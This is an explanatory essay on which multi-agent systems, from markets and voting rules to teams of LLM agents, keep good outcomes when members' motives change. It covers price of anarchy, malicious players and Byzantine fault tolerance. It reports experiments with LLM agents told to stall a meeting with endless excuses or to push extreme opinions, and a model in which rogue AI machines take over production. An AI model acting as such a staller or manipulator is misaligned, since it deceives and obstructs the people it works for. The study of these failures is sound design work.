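# Which multi-agent systems produce good outcomes even when their members' motivations change

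## What it means for a system to be robust to its members' motivations

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers whose separate choices together produce a result. Examples include markets, parliaments, the users of a shared fishery, and teams of AI programs that divide up a job. Some of these systems give much the same result whoever takes part, while others go wrong as soon as one member wants something different. Economists, political theorists and computer scientists have all studied this difference, mostly without reading one another's work. The question now also applies to the growing number of AI agents that trade and negotiate among themselves.

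An *agent* here is anything that chooses among actions to pursue some aim, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. An LLM agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that has a goal and can act in some environment, often with memory and tools. An agent's *motivation* is what its choices aim at, as distinct from its skill, its information and the options open to it. A group can fail badly even when nothing is wrong with its members' motivations. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents arrange a staff meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants, with each agent acting for one person. The professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and the others used GPT-5.4. They tested two versions of the agents' memory, and everyone wanted the meeting in both. When the agents kept each conversation in a separate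 memory, every attempt with three or more assistants failed, because the professor's agent could not combine what different assistants had told it. When each agent had a single memory for all its conversations, success with seven assistants rose from none to 90% of runs.

It is less obvious when a program has a motivation of its own. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose testing whether the agent can pursue its objective even when that conflicts with other agents or the system as a whole. A profit-seeking trader passes even if every other trader has the same objective, but a planner, an executor and a reviewer that exist only to produce one piece of code do not. The test is probably too strict here, because a reviewer that someone has tampered with has a separate aim, and the rest of the team still has to work with it.

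The *outcome* is whatever result one chooses to measure, such as a price, a decision or the number of fish left in the lake. A system is *robust to motivations* if its outcome changes little when its members' aims change in a specified way. No system withstands every possible change, so calling an institution robust means little unless one specifies the change.

### Describing a change in motives

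A change in members' motivations is called a *perturbation*. Perturbations differ in the share of members who change, which may be one trader in a thousand or half a committee. They also differ in how much each member changes. For example, a shopkeeper may begin to care slightly about her customers, or she may give away the stock. The direction of the change can differ too, since a member may become more selfish, more altruistic (giving weight to others' gains), spiteful (willing to accept a loss so that others lose) or arbitrary (aiming at something nobody can predict).

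The remaining feature is whether members' motivations change independently or together. Seven officials bribed by the same person can act as a faction, which makes them a greater threat than seven officials bribed by different people. This is a pressing problem with AI agents, because many of them can be copies of one model, and anything odd about that model's aims will then appear in all of them at once.

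*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population of 104 LLM agents. By default, five of them are instructed to hold an extreme position and never move from it. The experimenter can separately vary how many extremists there are, what position they hold and where they sit in the network. In a simulated congressional election, the agents gave ratings on seven-point scales before and after talking to one another. The average rating moved 2.8 to 2.9 points towards the extremists' position with three of the four language models tested, and 0.9 points with the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The five extremists' own ratings could shift the average by at most 0.3 points, so most of the movement came from agents whose instructions had not changed.

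The researchers measured this drift from the group's own starting point, so part of it might have happened with no extremists present. The extremists also ran on the same model as their audience, so some of the gap between models may reflect how well each one argues. Still, the same formal perturbation had about three times the effect in some populations as in another. To predict the result, one has to know how the unchanged members respond, as well as who changed and by how much.

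### Equilibrium and the social dilemma

A standard way to work out that response in game theory is to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual first example, two agents, A and B, start with 1 point each, and each can cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives the other agent 3. The table lists A's points first.

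| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents aim only at their own points, each gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone. It also has the lowest total in the table, 2 points against 6 for mutual cooperation. A *social dilemma* is any situation where each agent gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. Lee and colleagues warn that aligning AI agents one at a time does not guarantee a well-aligned population. Perhaps the simplest reason is that two agents, each perfectly loyal to its own user, will both defect in this game.

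The agents' motives can also change while the points stay the same. Suppose an agent values each of the other's points at a fraction *a* of one of its own. Defecting still gives it 1 extra point but leaves the other agent with 3 fewer, so it cooperates when 3*a* is greater than 1, or *a* is above one third. At *a* = 0.2 it cares somewhat about the other agent but still defects, while at *a* = 0.4 it cooperates.

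Spite is a negative *a*. It makes no difference in this game because a selfish agent already does the most harm the rules allow. A selfish pair is therefore robust to spite and to mild kindness, but it earns the lowest possible total. Two agents with *a* = 0.4 do better, earning 6 points between them, but their result is fragile. If one turns selfish, the total drops to 4, and the defector gets all of it.

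### Seven members under different rules

When a group has more than two members, the rule that combines their choices starts to matter. For example, a group of seven might have to choose between a good option and a bad one. All seven want the good option at first, but then some of them come to want the bad one.

Suppose all seven members of a group would vote for the good option. Under majority rule, that option still wins by four votes to three if three members' motives reverse, but it loses if a fourth member's do. Under unanimity, where the group needs all seven votes for the good option and otherwise falls back on the bad one, a single reversed member is enough to block it. Other groups add up what their members produce, as when seven households each maintain a stretch of an irrigation ditch. Each defector then reduces the work done by about a seventh of the total, so three defectors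 leave about four sevenths of it done.

Rules also differ in how much harm they let one member do. Under majority rule, the worst a member can do is vote the wrong way, so a spiteful member is no more dangerous than a bribed one. A spiteful household on the ditch could neglect its own stretch and also fill in a neighbour's, doubling the damage.

Whether reversals are independent or shared can outweigh all of this. Suppose each member has a one-in-ten chance of reversing.

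| Rule | Reversals needed to lose the good option | Chance of losing it if members reverse independently | Chance of losing it if all reverse together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 10% |
| Unanimity | 1 of 7 | 52% | 10% |

Majority rule is more than thirty times as likely to fail when the members' motivations change together as when they change independently. Unanimity is about a fifth as likely to fail, because a block of seven gives only one chance of a holdout instead of seven. The average loss for the ditch is a tenth either way, but when the members change together, the ditch is totally neglected one time in ten. Most of the protection that majority rule gives therefore comes from the members' independence, and seven copies of one AI model may be closer to one voter than to seven.

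Unanimity looks poor here partly because deadlock results in the bad option. If the group instead needed all seven votes to adopt the *bad* option, one member whose motivations have not reversed could block the other six. Whether a veto is fragile or safe therefore depends on what happens when the members fail to agree.

Groups can also end up requiring unanimity without choosing to. In a further version of the meeting experiment, Chugh and colleagues replaced one honest agent with a staller, which answered promptly but always had an excuse. The task did not specify how many people were enough for a meeting, or who could postpone it. With three assistants in a group chat, honest agents had booked the meeting in 90% of runs, both when every agent ran on GPT-5.4 and when Claude Opus 4.8 acted for the professor. With the staller present, the all-GPT-5.4 group never booked it, and the mixed group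 did so in 30% of runs. In the all-GPT-5.4 group, the professor's agent often booked a time with the willing assistants, then cancelled it when the staller objected. The samples are small (ten runs for each honest figure), but a fall from 90% to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. A stated quorum would presumably have removed much of the staller's power.

### Smith, Hume and Madison

Eighteenth-century writers asked the same question about trade and government. In "Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour", a chapter of *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith pointed out that a person in civilised society constantly needs the help of great multitudes but has barely enough time in a whole life to make a few friends, so benevolence can't supply all that help. We get our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because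 of "their regard to their own interest". Later in the book, Smith describes a merchant who invests at home for his own security and profit and is "led by an invisible hand" to serve a public end he never had in mind. Smith says only that the merchant "frequently" does more for society this way than when he sets out to help it.

Smith's argument is only that the trade he describes survives the loss of benevolence. That trade would not survive the loss of self-interest, because a baker who stops wanting money has no reason to bake for strangers. The argument also does not cover a baker who wishes his customers ill.

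In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume similarly argued that whoever designs a government should suppose every man a knave with no end but private interest, and should arrange matters so that this interest makes him "co-operate to public good". Hume thought it odd that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact, and gave two reasons. People behave worse in a party than alone, because their own side will approve of anything that serves it and so honour restrains them less. And an assembly decides by majority, so once self-interest sways most of its members, such as four out of seven, the whole body acts as if none were public-spirited. Hume also noted that kings differ in ambition and ability, so a power that is too great in one king's hands may be too small in the next one's. He expected large assemblies to be steadier because he presumed that their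 members are always about equal in capacity and virtue.

The American statesman Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the knave maxim from Hume, and it has remained in use since, although rules made for knaves can backfire when applied to people who are not knaves. James Madison applied the maxim to the design of government in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed United States constitution. (Hamilton also claimed the essay, but internal evidence favours Madison.) Each branch of government should have the means, and its officials the personal motives, to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Rival interests would make up for "the defect of better motives". This design also depends on a particular motive, since an official with no ambition to defend his office would not provide the resistance it requires.

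Madison also saw both problems from the seven-member example. He doubted that an absolute veto for the executive was safe, since a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He also worried that if a common interest united most citizens, the rights of the rest would be insecure. His remedy was a republic so large, with so many separate interests and sects, that an unjust majority would seldom form. This remedy corresponds to the independent column of the table, and it works only while the interests stay separate.

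### Stable outcomes and good ones

A bad outcome can be as stable as a good one. The self-interest that leads sellers to supply Smith's reader with dinner also leads them to plot against him. In a passage that Harper's reprinted as *Smith on the Conspiracies of Tradesmen* (2008), Smith remarked that people of the same trade seldom meet, even for merriment, without the conversation ending in some scheme to raise prices. The motive is the same in both cases, but the result depends on how easily the sellers can get together. Smith thought farmers combine less easily than merchants because farmers are scattered across the country, while merchants live in towns. A price ring among merchants could survive a complete change of membership if the new members also wanted to make money. The essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* uses the term "RAAPs"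 for processes, including harmful ones, that tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out the steps.

Calling an outcome good therefore requires a separate standard, stated in advance. A *valued outcome* is one that is good by such a standard, for example high total welfare, a surviving resource or a correct decision. Smith's standard in the invisible-hand passage was society's annual revenue, the exchange value of everything it produces in a year, regardless of who receives it. Madison called justice the purpose of government and was concerned for the weaker party. A policy that raised national revenue by taking a minority's property would be good by Smith's standard but not by Madison's.

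Even in the small table above, whether a change in motivation improves the outcome depends on the standard used. When both agents defect, each gets 1 point. If one becomes altruistic enough to cooperate while the other still defects, the total rises from 2 points to 4, but the worse-off agent's score falls from 1 to 0.

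## Theory of how much welfare is lost when players are selfish, altruistic or malicious

### Markets and the preferences people act on

The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is the modern counterpart of Smith's point about the baker. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) gives the usual statement, that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if markets are complete and agents are locally nonsatiated. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no change could help one person without hurting another. Markets are complete when everything people care about has a price, and an agent is locally nonsatiated when, whatever it has, there is some small change it would prefer. The theorem also requires that buyers and sellers take prices as given and that their trades have no unpriced side effects on others.

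The proof is short if people only trade goods that already exist. Suppose sharing out the goods differently would leave Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann could not have afforded her new basket, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least what they spent, since otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something they liked more. The new baskets therefore cost more in total than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so this is impossible.

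The proof doesn't depend on what Ann wants. If everyone's tastes changed overnight, the market would reach a different outcome that was also efficient. The theorem is robust to changes in motivation only because it measures efficiency by whatever preferences people act on. Efficiency in this sense also doesn't depend on how much each person has. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes a perfect market as maximising a measure of social welfare in which people count in proportion to what they own at the start.

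The theorem can fail when people are altruistic, even if they buy exactly what they would if they were selfish. Suppose two rich people each value an extra pound for a poor neighbour at 60p of their own money. Neither will give a pound alone, and if their concern doesn't affect what they buy for themselves, the market outcome is the same as if they were selfish. Yet if each gave 50p, the neighbour would gain a pound and each donor would be better off by the equivalent of 10p. The outcome that was efficient for selfish people is therefore inefficient for these two, because the neighbour's poverty now affects them and the market doesn't price that effect.

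The preferences people act on can also differ from their real ones, especially when software shops for them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that nobody can specify what they would choose in every case, so an AI agent that buys for someone will probably act on a slightly wrong version of their preferences. Suppose a household cares about how its food is produced, but its agent chooses only by price and taste. Even if the agent trades flawlessly and the market outcome is efficient by the agents' preferences, the household may eat food it would not have chosen.

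Prices can also become inaccurate because they reflect the agents' objectives instead of people's preferences. This affects even households that do their own shopping. Hadfield and Koh note that prices stay accurate if each buyer is too small to affect them and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, although individual households' baskets of goods will still be wrong. As with majority rule among seven members, the mistakes no longer average out if the agents share a bias, for instance towards a certain marketplace.

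Such mistakes can be harmless or even useful. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which the agents' distorted choices lead sellers to cut prices, which can leave consumers better off overall despite the mistakes. Mistakes seem to do more harm when agents match people with partners. In a model by Liang, AI "clones" search for matches among an infinite population of other clones. When enough traits matter, even small errors in the clones leave people worse off than if they had met just two candidates in person.

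The most extreme case in their survey is a model by Ely and Szentes, in which AI machines can produce either consumer goods or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one, and the market can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero.

Perrier proposes to repair the theorem for AI agents by treating the gap between what an agent pursues and what its owner wants as a delegation cost that the owner's budget must cover. If one agent hires another, the owner must pay for the total gap along the chain. The usual proof then works if this gap and other side effects of AI autonomy are priced or stay fixed. The practical difficulty is that somebody would have to measure the gap, and an owner who could measure it well could probably just correct the agent.

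### Pigou's two roads

Game theorists fix a measure of welfare in advance, usually the total cost to all players, and keep it while the players' motivations vary. If the measure changed with the players' preferences, it would be little help in working out how much welfare a change in motivations loses. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 1 means that no welfare is lost. When welfare is measured in benefits, the price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium.

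The classic example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. One unit of traffic, made up of many drivers, travels from one town to another. A wide road always takes an hour, and a narrow road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so selfish drivers all take it, and their total travel time is 1 hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, the other half would need only 30 minutes, and the total would be 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is the ratio of these two totals, 4/3.

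*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) models an altruistic driver as someone who counts her own delay plus the delay she adds for others, which is the traffic on the road multiplied by the rate at which delay rises with traffic. On the narrow road, each of these equals *x*. A driver who gives other people's delay a weight of *a*, as in the prisoner's dilemma earlier, therefore compares (1 + *a*)*x* with the hour on the wide road. At *a* = 1/2, two thirds of the drivers take the narrow road, and the total delay is 4/9 + 1/3 = 7/9, or about 0.78. This achieves eight ninths of the possible saving. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, altruism doesn't have to pass a threshold before it helps.

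The good outcome also persists when many drivers behave badly. Suppose some drivers always take the narrow road and the rest are fully altruistic. If 30% of all drivers are stubborn in this way, only another 20% join them, and the total travel time stays at 0.75. It rises only when the stubborn drivers exceed half. At 70%, every altruist takes the wide road, and the total is 0.49 + 0.3 = 0.79. The altruists fare worse, spending an hour each on the road while the stubborn drivers spend 42 minutes. In this example, selfish and spiteful drivers have the same effect, because the narrow road is both the quickest route and the only one where a driver can slow anyone down.

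Compensation works this well partly because every driver can use both roads. Suppose instead that there is one unit of commuters, who can use either road, and half a unit of lorries, which can use only the narrow road or a detour that takes an hour and a half. If everyone is selfish, the lorries and half the commuters use the narrow road, so it takes an hour, as the wide road does. The total travel time is 1.5.

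If the lorry drivers become fully altruistic, each one counts a trip on the narrow road as two hours, one of her own time and one of delay spread over the others, so she takes the detour. Commuters from the wide road then fill the space until the narrow road takes an hour again. The commuters save no time, each lorry driver loses half an hour, and the total rises to 1.75. If the commuters became altruistic too, it would fall to 1.25.

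The lorry drivers' reasoning is correct as long as everyone else keeps to the same route, but the selfish commuters change theirs. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves that if delays can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic, every mixture of selfish and altruistic drivers has a worse worst case than selfish drivers alone. If the steepness is limited, so is the harm, which peaks when half the traffic is selfish.

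### A bound that also covers players who are still learning

In complicated games, players may never find an equilibrium, so a guarantee that only holds in equilibrium isn't worth much. Tim Roughgarden's *smoothness* condition gets around this. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, restate it for AI learners. Take any two states of the game, a current one and a target. Imagine that each player in turn switches to her part in the target while everyone else stays where they are, and add up what the switchers would pay. The game is smooth if there are two numbers, λ above 0 and μ below 1, such that for every pair of states

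sum of the switchers' costs ≤ λ × (total cost of the target) + μ × (total cost of the current state).

Let the current state be an equilibrium and the target be the best possible state. No player gains by switching alone, so the current total can't exceed the sum on the left. Therefore current total ≤ λ × best total + μ × current total, and rearranging gives a price of anarchy of at most λ/(1 − μ). In *linear congestion games*, each player picks a set of roads, and each road's delay rises linearly with its number of users. With selfish players, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the bound is 2.5. This is higher than Pigou's 4/3 because each player is large enough to slow a road noticeably.

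The only property of equilibrium the argument uses is that no player would have done better on average by sticking to her part in the best state. A player's *regret* is how much lower her total cost would have been had she stuck to the single choice that was best in hindsight, and many simple learning rules push average regret towards zero. If all players learn at least this well, their average cost over time obeys the same bound, even if their behaviour never settles down. The argument does not cover an agent that repeats a losing choice forever.

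### Why altruism can make the worst case worse

*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) extended smoothness to players with any altruism level *a* from 0 to 1. Some of the bounds below are the paper's own results, and others come from earlier work it reports. In each row, all players have the same *a*.

| Type of game | Selfish players | Altruism level *a* | Fully altruistic players |
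|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | 2.5 | (5 + 4*a*)/(2 + *a*) | 3 |
| Cost sharing, *n* players | *n* | *n*/(1 − *a*) | no limit |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one road each, same choice for all | 4/3 | 4/(3 + *a*) | 1 |

In the top two rows, altruism makes the worst case worse, the opposite of its effect on Pigou's roads. The reason is easiest to see in cost sharing. Suppose ten households can use either a well that costs 1 or one that costs 20, and the users of each well split its cost evenly. If all ten use the expensive well, each pays 2. A selfish household would switch to the cheap well and pay 1, but this would raise the other nine households' bills by 2 in total. A household with *a* = 1/2 counts that increase as a loss of 1, which cancels its own saving, so it stays, and the ten can go on paying 20 in total when the cheap well would cost them 1.

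Altruism can also keep drivers on worse routes. Chen and colleagues describe a game with three drivers and six roads, in which each driver has a short route of two roads and a long route of three. The short routes don't overlap. In the version for fully altruistic drivers, the total cost is 9 if all of them take their short routes and 27 if all of them take their long routes. A driver who switches alone from her long route to her short one lowers her own cost by 1 but raises the other two drivers' combined cost by 1. The total stays the same, so a fully altruistic driver has no reason to switch, and the group can stay at 27.

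Selfish drivers would not get stuck there. The first would switch to save 1, and each of the others would then save more by following, until all three reached the best outcome. In both examples the players need to move together. Caring about each other doesn't coordinate them, and it can remove the selfish motive that would have led one of them to move first.

The *best* equilibrium improves with altruism in these games. Chen and colleagues show that in linear congestion games its cost is at most 2/(1 + *a*) times the optimum, a bound that falls from 2 for selfish players to 1 for fully altruistic ones. For cost sharing among ten players, the corresponding bound falls from about 2.9 to 1. Altruism therefore widens the gap between the guarantees for the best and worst equilibria, so it matters more which one the players reach.

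In a *valid utility game*, players choose resources and produce benefits, with diminishing returns as they cover more. Each player's payoff must be at least what she adds to the total benefit. For any mixture of altruism levels, the best possible total is at most twice the total at an equilibrium, where no player has reason to change her choice alone. For example, suppose one doctor can serve village A or village B, a second can serve only village A or stay at home, and the total is the number of villages with a doctor. If the first is in A and the second is at home, the total is 1, although it could be 2. The total stays at 1 if only the first moves to B or only the second goes to A, so even fully altruistic doctors have no reason to move unless they can agree to move together.

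Altruism improves the worst case in the last row, where every driver picks one road and all drivers have the same roads to choose from. It helps even if only some drivers are altruistic. When half are fully altruistic and half are selfish, the worst case is at most 1.2 times the optimum. This result holds only if each driver chooses a definite road. If there are as many identical roads as drivers and everyone picks at random, the expected total is almost twice the optimum. An altruist has no reason to stop randomising, since every road looks the same to her.

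In this literature, altruism weakens the welfare guarantee most when players care about some people more than others. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2013) lets each player weight every other player differently, so that she might care fully about a friend and not at all about a stranger. In linear congestion games, this weakens the guarantee to 17/3 (about 5.7), compared with 2.5 for selfish players and 3 for players who care about everyone equally. Chen and colleagues cite work by Hayrapetyan and others, who found that when each group of players in a road network minimises its joint cost, the total cost to all players at equilibrium can be higher than if they had acted separately.

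Rahn and Schäfer also identify a class of games where altruism and spite make no difference to the guarantee. In a *social contribution game*, each player bears the cost that her presence adds to society. On Pigou's narrow road, this would mean charging a driver for the delay she causes others. Her own cost is then the total cost minus what the total would have been without her. She can't change what the total would have been without her, so she can only lower her own cost by lowering the total. Giving society's cost a positive or negative weight doesn't change which choice she prefers, because she bears the full cost of any harm she does. This holds even if she wants to hurt society, as long as she also cares about her own cost. The result assumes that somebody can calculate each player's contribution correctly, which is much easier for two roads than for an economy.

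### Malicious players

A malicious player is a spiteful one who ignores her own costs. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer introduced the *price of malice* in 2006, in a game about inoculation against a virus. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) defines the price of malice similarly, as the price of anarchy with malicious players divided by the price of anarchy without them.

In Gairing's model, each player in a linear congestion game has some probability of being malicious, and the others know the probability but not who is malicious. When everyone has the same probability and the expected number of malicious players is *m*, the worst case for the rest is between about *m* + 2 and *m* + (3 + √(5 + 4*m*))/2 times the optimum. That is between 3 and 4 times for one expected malicious player, and between 7 and 9 times for five. These bounds depend on the number of malicious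 players rather than their share of the population, so five among a million can do as much damage in the worst case as five among a hundred.

Malicious players can do that much harm because Gairing's worst-case network offers every player a route along all the roads at once, and the malicious players take it. *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) studies a network without such routes. All traffic travels on parallel roads with linear delays. A malicious planner controls a share of it, and another planner routes the rest to minimise their total delay. The paper proves that the malicious planner can do no more harm than the same number of selfish drivers would. The delay for the rest is at most 4/3 of what it would otherwise have been, and also at most 1 + (half the malicious share) times what it would have been. On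 Pigou's roads with 20% malicious traffic, the other drivers' average time rises from 0.75 to 0.80 hours.

If the network gains one extra route through all the parallel roads in turn, the malicious planner sends all traffic along it, and the harm grows in proportion to the number of roads. As with the irrigation ditch, the damage a malicious member can do depends largely on which actions the system allows.

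Malicious players can also improve the outcome. Gairing takes the game with three drivers and six roads and makes the delay on each road equal to the number of users. When all three drivers are selfish, they can be stuck on their long routes with a delay of 5 each, because a driver who switches alone still faces a delay of 5. If all three took their short routes, each would face a delay of only 2. If each driver instead has a small probability *p* of being malicious and clogging all six roads, the extra traffic adds more expected delay to a three-road route than to a two-road one, so every selfish driver takes her short route. In the only equilibrium, a selfish driver's expected delay is then 2 + 4*p*. At *p* = 0.1 that is 2.4, less than half the worst case without malicious drivers.

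Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou likewise found networks where malicious traffic makes the selfish drivers better off, and others where it does great harm. These improvements come from disturbing a bad equilibrium, so they give little reason to expect malice to help where the players were already doing well.

### What worst-case bounds leave out

A bound on the worst equilibrium doesn't show how often players reach it. Full altruism raises the bound for linear congestion games from 2.5 to 3, but altruists might still do better than selfish players in nearly every real network. Gemp and colleagues offer some evidence that learners can do well by taking one another's losses into account. Their AI agents start out selfish, and each adjusts how much weight it gives to the others' losses when its own results get worse. This improved results for each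 agent and for the group in several tests, including a prisoner's dilemma and a traffic network where an extra road slows everyone down. These are a handful of small games, but they suggest that players may reach the bad equilibria described above less often than the constructed examples imply.

Welfare can also change a lot even when the bound does not. Valid utility games have a limit of 2 at every level of altruism, meaning that welfare is at least half the best possible. Chen and colleagues report a result by Blum and others that this limit holds even if extra players behave arbitrarily. But if the best possible welfare is 100, a change in the members' motivations could still lower welfare from 100 to 50 without breaking the limit. Only the guaranteed minimum is robust to changes in motivation, which may be enough if half the best outcome is acceptable but is useless otherwise.

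Total travel time counts every hour equally, no matter who loses it. On Pigou's roads with 70% stubborn drivers, the total is only 5% above the optimum, but all the altruists have the slow journey. If that continues for long, some of them will presumably stop being altruistic. These models can't represent that change because they fix each player's motivation before the game begins.

These models also fix the actions available to members. In a congestion game, a driver can't bribe the road authority or close a competitor's route, whereas Smith's merchants did their harm by meeting and agreeing on a price. A bound that holds for every motivation still covers only the actions in the model, so it doesn't limit the harm a malicious member can do by finding another action.

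## Theory of rules that tolerate deviant members, and what rules cannot cover

Suppose nine people estimate the weight of a sack of grain, in kilograms, as 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. The mean and the median (the middle figure when they are sorted by size) are both 10. The seller then bribes the person who said 8 and one who said 9, and both report 1,000 instead. The mean rises to about 230, but the median rises only to 11.

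The median gives this protection whatever the liars want and however far they exaggerate. Four liars out of nine can't push it outside the range of the honest reports, although five could put it anywhere. The median also removes one reason to lie. Someone who wants the result to be as close as possible to her own estimate can't move the median towards it by giving a more extreme report on the same side, whereas she could move the mean that way. But the median discounts honest outliers as much as dishonest ones. If the person who said 12 was the only one to use a scale, her report should have counted for more.

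### An auction with a spiteful bidder

In a *second-price auction*, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Ann values a painting at £100 and bids that amount. If the highest rival bid is below £100, she wins and pays the rival's bid, and no other winning bid would have lowered the price. If the highest rival bid is above £100, she loses, but she could have won only by paying more than £100. Bidding her true value is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that no other bid would serve her better, whatever the others do.

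This argument assumes that a bidder cares only about her own gain. Suppose Ben values the painting at £60. If he bids £60, Ann wins and gains £40. If he resents Ann and knows her value, he can bid £99, which costs him nothing and cuts her gain to £1.

Ben can do a different sort of damage if he is unsure of Ann's value. Suppose he thinks her value is equally likely to be £70 or £100, and he counts each pound she gains as a loss of 50p to himself. In whole pounds, his best bid is still £99. His expected loss, including his resentment, is then £5.25, compared with £12.50 if he bids his true value of £60. But if Ann's value turns out to be £70, Ben wins and pays £70 for a painting worth £60 to him and £70 to her.

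If Ben only raises the price, money moves from Ann to the seller and the total value stays the same, but if he wins, £10 of value is lost. If he disliked the seller as much as he dislikes Ann, he would have no reason to bid above £60, because every pound Ann loses on the price goes to the seller. The auction therefore withstands general ill will better than a grudge against one bidder.

Ann should still bid honestly when Ben is spiteful, but her honest bid no longer ensures a good result. Eliaz (2002) likewise points out in *Fault Tolerant Implementation* that one player who bids above everyone's true value can send the item to the wrong person, even if the others all bid truthfully.

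### Traitors among the generals

Votes and medians only work if everyone counts the same reports, but a dishonest member can tell different people different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this difficulty using an army whose generals communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor who can behave in any way at all. Computer scientists now call such a member *Byzantine*. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

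With three generals, one traitor makes it impossible to guarantee that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and also follow the same order as each other. Suppose a loyal lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander but hears from the other lieutenant that the order was "retreat". If the other lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the lieutenant has to attack. But the commander may be the traitor and have sent two different orders. The lieutenant can't tell these cases apart, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant who receives "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat by sending them different orders.

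Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones still have two true copies each. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* traitors, so a group of seven can withstand two. Before Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them, according to a note on the paper.

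The traitors rely on misreporting what others told them. If every general signs his messages and nobody can forge a signature, a lieutenant who sees two conflicting orders knows that the commander sent both. Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a good decision. Lamport and colleagues suggest that the generals could vote on whether to attack. They argue that a few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That seems too optimistic, since loyal generals can be closely divided between a sound plan and a disastrous one.

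As with majority rule, the protection is weaker when members change together. If each of seven members has a 10% chance of becoming a traitor, the chance of three or more traitors is 2.6% when members change independently and 10% when they all change together. The group must also know how many members it has, so open networks such as blockchains need a way to stop one person from posing as thousands.

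### Members who follow the rules only when it pays

Halpern's talk *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* contrasts two ways of modelling agents. Research on distributed computing and cryptography divides them into good agents, which follow the protocol, and bad agents, which do all they can to subvert it, while game theory assumes that every agent maximises its own utility. In computing, the good agents are usually machines programmed to obey. As Eliaz notes, a social planner can't program people and has to make obedience in their interest. If every member of a group would cheat for a small gain, they all count as traitors under a Byzantine protocol, and its guarantee no longer holds.

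In 2005, Aiyer and co-authors proposed a model that combines the two traditions. Byzantine nodes may do anything, altruistic nodes follow the protocol even against their own interest, and rational nodes follow it only if no alternative benefits them more. The designer assumes a limit on the number of Byzantine nodes and tries to make following the protocol the best choice for rational ones. If this succeeds, the system can keep working even if all its altruistic nodes turn selfish, but not if more than a few nodes turn malicious.

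Eliaz applied a similar idea to institutions. A planner wants the outcome to depend on the members' preferences, which the members know but the planner does not. Up to *k* members are "faulty", meaning they may do anything, and nobody knows who they are. Eliaz mainly has mistakes in mind, but says faulty members could also be malicious or belong to a minority with unknown preferences. One of his examples is an Israeli election in which, on his account, Arab voters stayed home to punish Ehud Barak, although they preferred him to Ariel Sharon.

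In a *k-fault-tolerant equilibrium*, each member's action is best for her whatever up to *k* others do, as long as the rest keep to their equilibrium actions. When *k* is zero, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when *k* includes everyone else, each action is a dominant strategy. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is a dominant strategy, but one deviant bidder can still spoil the outcome. Eliaz therefore also requires that the outcome remain one the planner wanted even if any *k* members deviate.

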